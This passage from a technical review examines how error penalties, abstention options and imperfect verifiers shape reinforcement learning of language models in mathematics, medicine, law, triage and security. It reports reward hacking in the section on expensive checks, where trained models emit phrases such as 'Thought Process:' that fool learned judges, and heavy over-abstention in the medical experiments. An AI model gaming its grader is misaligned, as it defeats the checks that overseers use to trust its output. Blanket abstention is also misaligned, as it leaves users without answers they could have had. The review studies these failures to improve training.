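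Wei and colleagues also graded their main model with three different judges. The model's share of right answers exceeded its share of wrong ones by 35.6 to 39.7 points with all three, so the result doesn't depend on any one judge. This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent gradings would be, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which nine leading models used as judges gave about as much information as two independent votes.

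### Using a judge's probability instead of its verdict

A model judge that outputs 1 or 0 also assigns a probability to each. Su and colleagues used the probability of a 1 as a soft reward, so a borderline answer might earn 0.6 instead of 1 or 0. The table gives accuracy on college-level exam questions in many subjects, for three training algorithms and two judges.

| Algorithm | 72-billion-parameter judge: verdict / probability | 7-billion-parameter judge: verdict / probability |
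|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 26.6 / 30.3 | 27.3 / 31.2 |
| REINFORCE++ | 30.3 / 28.8 | 29.1 / 29.0 |
| RLOO | 28.4 / 30.6 | 28.1 / 30.0 |

The soft reward helped with two of the algorithms but not the third. In school mathematics it changed accuracy by less than a point, probably because the judge's confidence was nearly always high when it classified an answer as matching the reference or not.

If the judge draws its verdict at random from its own probabilities, the soft reward has the same average as the verdict, without the noise from the random draw. It doesn't correct bias in those probabilities, so a fabricated answer to which the judge assigns an 80% chance of being right earns 0.8.

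With an error penalty, the natural soft reward for an answer the judge gives probability s of being correct is (1+λ)s − λ. If the judge is well calibrated, this reward has the same average as a perfect verifier's and needs no correction for α and β. But calibration errors distort the reward more when λ is high. If the judge assigns 95% to answers that are right 80% of the time, then at λ = 9 they earn +0.5 each, although a perfect verifier would give them −1 on average. Su and colleagues didn't test soft rewards with a penalty or an abstention option.

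The smaller judge, trained on 160,000 of the larger judge's verdicts, worked about as well as a source of rewards. As the training set grew from 20,000 to 100,000 questions, accuracy across subjects rose from 30.8% to 35.0% when the smaller judge supplied the rewards, but fell from 26.2% to 16.9% when a rule did. The larger judge also graded the tests, which could favour models trained on its verdicts, although it agreed closely with GPT-4o.

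### Correcting rewards that have no answer key

When there is no reference answer to check against, test-time reinforcement learning rewards whichever answer the model gives most often. Suppose 18 of 32 responses give the same wrong answer, ten give the right one and four give other wrong answers. Under GRPO, the popular wrong answer gets an advantage of +0.88 and the right one gets −1.13, so training makes the mistake more common.

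*TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a second model, the rectifier, trained on a small set of questions with known answers. The rectifier's reward is 1 − 2(s − c)², where s is its score for a candidate answer and c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise, with a small deduction when its written reason contradicts the score. Its training gives extra weight to popular wrong answers and unpopular right ones. *TRUER* then freezes the rectifier and uses it on new questions. For each question, the rectifier checks the most common answer and, if it rejects that, the second most common. If it accepts neither, no response to that question earns a reward.

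Their counts of correct and incorrect rewards translate into α and β for two runs with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Test questions | Majority vote: α / β | With the rectifier: α / β |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 57.8% / 1.5% | 5.4% / 3.1% |
| AMC 2023 | 64.8% / 1.4% | 5.4% / 16.3% |

The rectifier removed most of the false acceptances but added false rejections. In the second row, it had been trained only on MATH problems, which may be why it rejected so many correct answers there. With a binary reward, the drop in false acceptances is worth the extra false rejections, but a β of 16.3% would rule out any error penalty above about 5.

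The better rewards also produced better models. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained three times on the AMC problems averaged 55.4% with majority voting, 60.0% with the rectifier and 64.7% with true answers as the reward. In the run that Shen and colleagues timed, the rectifier made each update take 23.7% longer, not counting the time spent training it. All their tests were in mathematics, where a program can easily group equivalent answers.

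### When every check is expensive

Guo and colleagues trained for 10,400 steps with 512 responses per step, which required about 5.3 million checks. A human expert spending one minute on each check would need almost 89,000 hours, so anyone who wants expert judgement in the reward has to use it sparingly.

A designer can reduce the checker's workload by checking fewer responses. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a group of 32 responses with three distinct answers needs only three checks. TRUER needs at most two checks. A designer can also buy labels for only some of the problems. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which training on self-generated rewards collapsed without outside labels. Labeling 20% of the problems prevented the collapse when the researchers chose the problems for their likely value, but not when they chose them at random. With partial labeling, mistakes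 on the unchecked problems may continue to earn rewards.

Another way is to run a check that takes little compute on everything and a more accurate one on part of the results. *TinyV*, one of the methods in Gupta and Joshi's review, sends only the answers that a rule rejects to a small model. This raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and the time per training step by 6%. Such a second check reduces false rejections, but it can't remove false acceptances and may add more. Suppose the judge with α = 33.6% and β = 16.2% rechecks the answers rejected by the rule that rejects 10.4% of right answers, and that their errors are independent. Together they reject only 1.7% of right answers but accept 33.6% of wrong ones. At λ = 9 the threshold becomes 0.87, close to the intended 0.9, whereas with the rule alone the model being trained should never answer. At λ = 1 the threshold falls from 0.56 to 0.25.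 A lenient second check therefore works better with a high penalty than with a low one, as long as the model being trained doesn't find a kind of wrong answer that nearly always passes.

Experts are most useful for checking the accepted answers, which this arrangement never rechecks. Some auditing can happen before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and compared the original tests with the larger set. This comparison predicted well which tasks would later reward wrong programs, and repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the problem. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) generates deliberately wrong answers and looks for any that the verifier accepts. It warns that a clean result covers only the cases it generated.

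Audits during training have to be frequent if the model has already found a weakness in the checker. In the arithmetic experiments with built-in faults, progress that would otherwise have plateaued was only delayed when a perfect checker was used at every tenth step. Preventing collapse required a perfect checker at every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

The third option is a learned judge for every response, which takes little enough compute to run millions of times but is the easiest to exploit. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that model-based verifiers were more accurate than rules on fixed sets of answers but more vulnerable to reward hacking in training. It recommends rules where they work well, rules backed by a model elsewhere, and verifiers that output only a classification rather than a written judgement. In one experiment in Gupta and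 Joshi's review, 94% of a model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which its judge accepted as correct. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, such phrases and single symbols passed 80.6% of the time on average, so writing one would earn more than abstaining on average at any penalty below about 4.2. In another experiment, retraining a judge on known tricks prevented collapse, but a new search found phrases that still passed 9% to 31% of the time.

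## Choosing a reward for a domain

So far the penalty λ has been a number the designer picks. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest 100 for medical diagnosis and 1 for homework help. Those values reflect how much harm an error does, but the penalty should also depend on whether anyone catches the error, because a wrong answer that someone spots in ten seconds does little damage, however bad its consequences would have been.

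### From costs to a penalty

Let a correct answer be worth 1 to the user. An error that nobody catches costs C, an abstention costs h (in delay or an expert's time) and checking an answer costs k, all in the same units. If the user acts on answers without checking them, an answer with probability p of being right is worth p − C(1 − p) on average, and an abstention is worth −h. Answering is better when

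$$p > \frac{C-h}{1+C}$$

With C = 9 and h = 0, the threshold is 0.9, as it was for λ = 9. If an abstention loses as much as a right answer gains (h = 1), the threshold falls to 0.8. A reward that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for an abstention has the same threshold if its penalty for a wrong answer is (C − h)/(1 + h), which falls from 9 to 4 as h rises from 0 to 1.

If the user checks every answer and discards the wrong ones, an answer is worth p − k on average. If abstaining is worth 0, answering is better whenever p > k. With k = 0.1, the threshold is 0.1 instead of 0.9, and the matching penalty is 1/9 instead of 9. The harm an undetected error would do no longer affects the threshold, because the user catches every error.

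Most checks miss something. If a share m of the errors gets through, an answer is worth p − k − mC(1 − p), and the matching penalty is

$$\lambda = \frac{k + mC}{1-k}$$

When the cost of a check is small, the required penalty λ is roughly that cost plus the cost of the errors the check misses. With C = 9 and k = 0.1, a check that misses one error in ten requires λ = 1.1, ten times the penalty for a perfect check.

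The value of m should reflect what users actually do. With these costs, a perfect check is worth making unless the answer is more than about 99% likely to be right, but busy people skip worthwhile checks. They may skip more of them as a model improves.

An organisation can also review every case. *DATUM* (2026) compares the expected cost of its language-model system for spatial reasoning with that of full review, as the cost of a missed error rises from 1 to 200 times that of a review. If a system sends 30% of cases to a reviewer and misses an error in 1% of all cases, it is cheaper than full review only when a missed error costs less than 70 times as much as a review, ignoring the cost of running the model.

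The table applies the formula to five domains, with two versions of medicine. The costs are assumptions for illustration, and abstaining is free throughout.

| Use | Who checks | C | k | m | Penalty λ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A proof checker | 100 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| Code with tests | A test suite | 20 | 0.05 | 10% | 2.2 | 68% |
| Treatment advice in a clinic | A doctor | 100 | 0.3 | 5% | 7.6 | 88% |
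| Treatment advice at home | Nobody | 100 | 0 | 100% | 100 | 99% |
| Legal citation | A lawyer who looks it up and reads it | 50 | 0.2 | 2% | 1.5 | 60% |
| Everyday fact | Nobody | 1 | 0 | 100% | 1 | 50% |

### Formal proof and software

A binary reward suits formal proof. A model that finds a valid proof once in a hundred attempts is still worth running, and an error penalty would only teach it to give up. Mohamadi and colleagues say that verification can take anything from milliseconds for trivia to hours for formal proofs. But those hours are mostly computer time. If the model also translates the problem into a formal statement, the translation needs a separate check and penalty, because a proof checker can't detect a mistranslation. Informal proofs are different because a mathematician has to read them. If the reading time is worth half as much as a correct proof, the matching penalty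 for a wrong proof is 1.

For software, a reward for passing every test is a good start, but tests miss some defects. In the table, these missed defects account for nearly all of the penalty for code, so tests that catch more defects would reduce the penalty far more than faster tests would.

Automatic tools can also reduce the time needed to check alarms. According to *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), an engineer typically needs 10 to 20 minutes to inspect an alarm from a bug-finding tool. Methods based on language models took between 2 and 110 seconds per alarm, and the best of them removed 94–98% of the false alarms. With such a filter, engineers can use a bug-finding model that raises more alarms.

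### Medicine

Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B using several penalties on questions from MedMCQA, a set of short medical entrance exam questions. They also tested it on MedQA, whose questions describe a patient at length. Every question had four options plus "I don't know".

| λ | Threshold | MedMCQA: answered / wrong (%) | Accuracy on answered | MedQA: answered / wrong (%) | Accuracy on answered |
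|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100 / 49.9 | 50.1% | 100 / 47.5 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 50% | 53.8 / 21.9 | 59.3% | 75.6 / 32.8 | 56.6% |
| 2 | 67% | 21.1 / 5.2 | 75.5% | 26.0 / 7.1 | 72.8% |
| 5 | 83% | 7.3 / 0.9 | 87.0% | 5.6 / 0.8 | 85.7% |

With λ = 10, the model abstained on more than 99% of the questions in both sets. At the lower penalties, the tendency to abstain carried over to MedQA, although the model had not trained on questions of that form. But abstaining also eliminated most of its correct answers. If the true penalty for an error is 5 points, the λ = 5 model scores only 1.6 points per 100 MedMCQA questions, barely more than a model that never answers.

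A moderate penalty is unsafe on MedMCQA for a designer unsure of the true error cost, although it was safe on competition mathematics. At an error cost of 5, the λ = 1 model loses 77 points per 100 MedMCQA questions and the λ = 2 model loses 10, so always abstaining would be better than using either. The model is less accurate on medicine than the other model was on mathematics, and it is also worse at identifying the questions it is likely to get wrong. On the MedMCQA questions that the λ = 1 model mostly declined, the unpenalised model was right 37.6% of the time, 12.5 percentage points below its overall accuracy. The same gap in mathematics was 55 percentage points.

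A designer can't predict from the penalty alone how often the trained model will answer. With λ = 1, this model abstained on 46% of the MedMCQA questions. The two models that Jha and colleagues trained on the same dataset with equivalent rewards abstained on 16% and 78%. The prompts and training differed, but the spread is wide enough that a designer has to measure coverage on held-out questions.

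None of these models is fit to give patients unchecked advice. With an error penalty of λ = 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% likely to be correct, and training it would require a checker that wrongly rejects fewer than 1% of correct answers. A lower penalty is reasonable if a doctor actually checks the advice. Written advice also needs a reward that covers more than the final choice, such as FaithMed's reward for using evidence, though an additive clinical rubric can make the advice worse.

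A hospital may prefer to set an error budget. In *Conformal Selective Acting*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) imagine a hospital whose contract lets at most 5% of released answers fail an automatic check of doses, contraindications and guideline citations. Their program adjusts the cut-off for releasing answers as results come in. Under assumptions about how fast the model changes, they prove a limit on the failure rate that holds at every moment, even while the hospital keeps retraining the model. The limit is 5% plus an allowance that shrinks as the system releases more answers, so it is loosest at the start, when a run of failures would breach the contract.

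An error budget doesn't replace a cost, because it limits only the average error rate. Suppose 90% of the released answers are 99% likely to be right and the other 10% are 60% likely to be right. The overall error rate is 4.9%, which is within the budget. But if C = 9, each answer with a 60% chance of being right loses 3 points on average, and the hospital would do better to withhold it.

### Law and citations

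A database lookup shows within seconds whether a cited court case or paper exists, so invented citations are quick to catch. A reader needs much longer to find out whether a real source supports the claim.

Goyal's Stanford student project, *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to cite references that exist. The reward was the share of references found in two scholarly databases minus twice the share not found, with a deduction of up to 0.1 for uncited sentences. An answer without references got −1. In 160 answers to 40 medical questions, the share of invented references fell from 85.5% to 76.7%, and the number of real ones rose from 168 to 287. The database checker seems adequate for this purpose, since in a test on 47 references it accepted no false ones and rejected about 7.7% of the real ones.

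Goyal set the reward for citing nothing at −1 to prevent that strategy, but it can still score higher than citing references. If a share v of the references exists, the reward is about 3v − 2, which is below −1 whenever v is less than a third. The average reward was −1.56 before training and −1.31 afterwards, so a model that cited nothing would have outscored both versions. The audit found no sign that the model had adopted this strategy, presumably because it rarely, if ever, left out references during training.

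The reward also ignored relevance, and on one niche question the trained model drifted towards famous papers that were off-topic. This replaces invented references, which a program can catch, with irrelevant ones, which only a reader can catch. The share of references with a DOI, an identifier that leads directly to the paper, fell from 54% to 14%, which makes references slower to look up. Once the model is in use, a program could delete references that don't exist, so the training penalty would do more good if it applied to real sources that don't support the claim. A legal assistant needs the same split between the program's checks and the training penalty, but the evidence here comes from one small medical project.

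### Everyday facts

A ternary reward with a penalty of λ = 1 suits most everyday questions, where nobody checks the answer and a mistake does about as much harm as a right answer does good. TruthRL provides direct evidence for this choice, since wrong answers to factual questions fell by at least half with that penalty. Where the stakes differ between users, a reward for accurate stated confidence fits better, as long as the service shows users the model's confidence.

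### When errors differ in kind

A single λ treats all wrong answers to a question alike. In triage, where staff decide how urgently a patient needs care, a missed emergency can be fatal, while a false alarm wastes time and a hospital bed. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) simulates such a case, with a cost of 20 for sending home a patient with sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), 6 to 8 for precautionary treatment, and at most 2 for appropriate care. The table below simplifies this case and adds the option of asking a doctor, at an assumed cost of 4.

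| Model's decision | Cost if the patient has sepsis | Cost if not |
|---|---|---|
| Send home | 20 | 0 |
| Admit | 2 | 7 |
| Ask a doctor | 4 | 4 |

If the probability of sepsis is s, the expected penalty is 20s for sending the patient home and 7 − 5s for admitting them. The model should send the patient home when s is below 20%, admit them when it is above 60% and ask a doctor in between. Sending someone home therefore requires 80% confidence, but admitting them requires only 60%. No single λ can produce both cut-offs, because λ sets the same confidence threshold for both answers.

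The rewards for right decisions affect the cut-off as much as the penalties do. In *AdsWorldEngine*, Zuo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to decide when Microsoft's Copilot assistant should show an advertisement. The reward was 1 for a right decision, −1 for a missed opportunity and −2 for an unwanted ad. If an ad is suitable with probability q, the expected reward is 3q − 2 for showing it and 1 − 2q for withholding it. The model should therefore show the ad when q is above 60%. With equal penalties the cut-off would have been 50%, so doubling the penalty for an unwanted ad raised it by only 10 percentage points.

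Each conversation has one correct label, so the responses in a group can receive only two different rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, would therefore have cancelled the difference between the penalties, so Zuo and colleagues left that step out. Their model found as many suitable moments for ads as a prompted GPT-5 and had a 39% lower rate of unwanted ads. After imitation training alone, that rate had been 75% lower than GPT-5's, but the model had found 17% fewer suitable moments. Reinforcement learning therefore made the model show ads more often, despite the heavier penalty for unwanted ones. The results don't include a run with equal penalties, so it is unclear how much the unequal penalties contributed.

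A reasonable-looking reward table can also favour the wrong decision. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to sort computer security alerts in a simulated company:

| Model's decision | Reward if the alert is an attack | Reward if it is a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Close the alert | −1 | 1 |
| Send it to an analyst | 0.5 | 0 |

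If the probability of an attack is a, closing the alert earns 1 − 2a on average and sending it on earns 0.5a. Closing therefore earns more whenever a is below 40%, a threshold few security teams would want. Before reinforcement learning, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts about types of attack it had not trained on. Afterwards, the figure was between 43% and 86% across six runs. A second round of supervised training in place of reinforcement learning reduced it to 13%.

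Canale suspects that the model learned the 40% cut-off, but could not test this because every trained model stated 90% confidence in every answer. A penalty of 5 for closing an attack should have lowered the cut-off to 15%. In two runs with that penalty, the model closed 43% and 70% of the unfamiliar attacks, against 57% and 68% in the matching runs without it. GRPO's normalisation probably weakened the penalty's effect, as Canale notes. The penalty would have to be 98.5 to make the model send on every alert with more than a 1% chance of being an attack.

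Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, used a longer list of penalties. They trained a Gemini model with GRPO to interview simulated patients, with up to 3 points for the quality of the consultation and deductions for particular errors. The table shows three of these errors and how often they occurred in 256 scenarios designed to provoke unsafe behaviour. (Under-triage here means failing to send a patient in a life-threatening crisis to urgent or emergency care.)

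| Error | Penalty | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending a treatment unsafe for this patient | 3 | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| Missing a warning sign of acute harm | 2 | 10.9% | 6.2% |
| Under-triage | 1.5 | 30.5% | 12.9% |

These improvements are large, but they reflect the whole training, so they don't isolate the effect of making the penalties unequal. The order of the penalties is also debatable. Schmidgall and colleagues point out that an automatic filter can stop an unsafe prescription but can't detect a question the agent never asked. Errors of omission are therefore more likely to go undetected, so by the formula above they should carry a larger penalty. Yet under-triage, which often results from an unasked question, carries half the penalty of an unsafe treatment.

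Under-triage sometimes carries no extra penalty. Only the largest deduction within each group of errors counts, so an agent that has already missed a warning sign loses 2 points whether or not it then sends the patient to emergency care. The consultation score does depend partly on urgency, however. None of the three measures counts needless emergency referrals, so they can't show whether the model started making more of them.

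*From SFT to RL* (2026), a study of models that look for security flaws in code, uses a baseline reward that weights all errors equally, with +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Under this reward, a model does best by reporting a flaw only when it is more than 50% likely to be real. But if inspecting a report takes 15 minutes and a missed flaw causes 1,000 minutes of work, it is worth reporting anything with more than a 1.5% chance of being a real flaw.

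### Can unequal penalties backfire?

Raising the penalty for one error usually produces more of the opposite error. *CRS-Triage* (2026), tested on emergency department records, tried several ratios of the under-triage penalty to the over-triage penalty. Higher ratios led to fewer missed cases and more false alarms, and a ratio of 3 was the practical compromise. At the extreme, a model labels every case an emergency, which is the triage equivalent of always abstaining. *LLM-Guided Evolution for Medical Decision Pipelines* (2026) improves triage programs by selection and gives extra weight to catching emergencies. To avoid programs that label every case an emergency, it rejects any with an accuracy below 50%.

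Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) found in *Misaligned by Design* that, in two applications of machine learning, it was better to train a classifier with a neutral loss and adjust its predictions afterwards for unequal error costs than to build those costs into training. They explain that a classifier has to learn to tell cases apart as well as choose a label. Unequal penalties encourage the right choice but can weaken the incentive to learn. For instance, a triage model that refers every patient avoids the more serious error, so learning to tell patients apart reduces its penalty by less.

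Mohamadi and colleagues found the opposite in mathematics, where models trained for a high penalty did better than a cut-off on stated confidence. Autor and colleagues studied classifiers rather than language models trained by reinforcement learning, so neither result establishes which approach is better in the other setting. A designer whose errors have unequal costs should train both a cost-sensitive model and a neutral one, then compare them at the intended costs.

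### Whose costs?

Most of the numbers in these reward tables are judgements. *SA-DRL* (2026), which trains a ransomware detector that is not a language model, penalises a miss four times as heavily as a false alarm. It claims that a miss is worse, but not that the fourfold ratio was measured. People also disagree about the numbers because errors affect them differently. A missed emergency harms the patient, while a crowded hospital also has to handle unnecessary referrals.

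Developers can at least find out which costs a model acts on. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) asks a model for the probability that a patient needs emergency care and, in a separate query, for its recommendation. It then calculates the ratio of costs that best explains the model's decisions. A model that refers patients only when the probability exceeds 75%, for example, acts as though an unnecessary referral were three times as bad as a missed emergency. Developers could run the same test after training to check whether the model learned the ratio they intended.

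People who agree on costs must still decide how much weight to give the worst outcomes. The formulas above minimise the average cost. In the sepsis simulation, a more cautious method cut the average cost of the worst cases from 10.2 to 6.7 but raised the overall average from 1.63 to 1.97, so a hospital could reasonably choose either method.

Accuracy scores do not show such choices. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini missed the fewest urgent cases, catching 98.4% of them, although it did not have the best overall score. A service that mainly wants to avoid missing emergencies could sensibly prefer it.

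### Usefulness

A model that often says "I don't know" may drive its users to one that doesn't. Suppose a user who gets no answer asks a rival model and acts on its answer, which is right with probability r. Abstaining then has an expected value of r − C(1 − r) instead of 0, so answering is better whenever p > r, however large C is. If the rival is right 70% of the time and C = 9, the threshold for answering falls from 90% to 70%. If only half the users switch and the rest go without an answer, for a payoff of 0, it falls to 80%.

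This is a good reason not to set penalties as though every abstention prevented an error. But it doesn't justify a binary reward, which favours answering even when the rival is far more likely to be right. Also, r should be the rival's accuracy on the questions the first model declines. Because those are mostly hard, r is probably well below the rival's overall accuracy. The abstention experiments measured only answers, so they don't show how many people would leave.

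Asking a cautious model again can recover some answers. Mohamadi and colleagues repeated the same prompt when their λ = 1 model abstained on a logic puzzle, up to 64 attempts in all. Right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, and wrong ones from 3% to 7%. About 79% of the extra answers were right, which is good enough when the penalty for an error is 1 but not when it is 9. A user who keeps pressing a model for an answer may weaken its caution in the same way.

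Developers can also make abstentions less frustrating for users. Identifying the missing detail, or passing the question to an expert, has a lower h than replying only "I don't know".

### One model for many domains

A general assistant may get questions about a proof, a drug and a film. Training a separate specialist model for each penalty multiplies the compute required. Mohamadi and colleagues' medical models were small, but each still took 22 to 33 GPU-hours to train.

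A developer could instead train one model with a different penalty for each type of question, such as 1 for films and 19 for doses. The model could then infer the penalty from the subject instead of reading it from the prompt, which models do poorly. Some evidence suggests that a model can learn a penalty for one particular action. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a diagnostic agent whose reward subtracted a penalty for every test it ordered, normally between 0 and 1. After training with a penalty of 10 for a complete blood count, the agent ordered that test in 2.5% of cases instead of 19.2%. Its diagnostic score fell from 84.1 to 81.9, because the test is often informative.

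A model can learn to avoid one overpriced test much more easily than it can learn a separate confidence threshold for each subject, and the subject is only a rough guide to how much harm an error would do. A question about the maximum dose of a drug may come from a nurse with a patient waiting or from a student revising for an exam. Training can teach a model to be more careful about doses than about films, but the organisation that deploys it knows more about who is asking and who will check the answers. That organisation can adjust the threshold for its own users if it calibrates the model's confidence scores on their questions.
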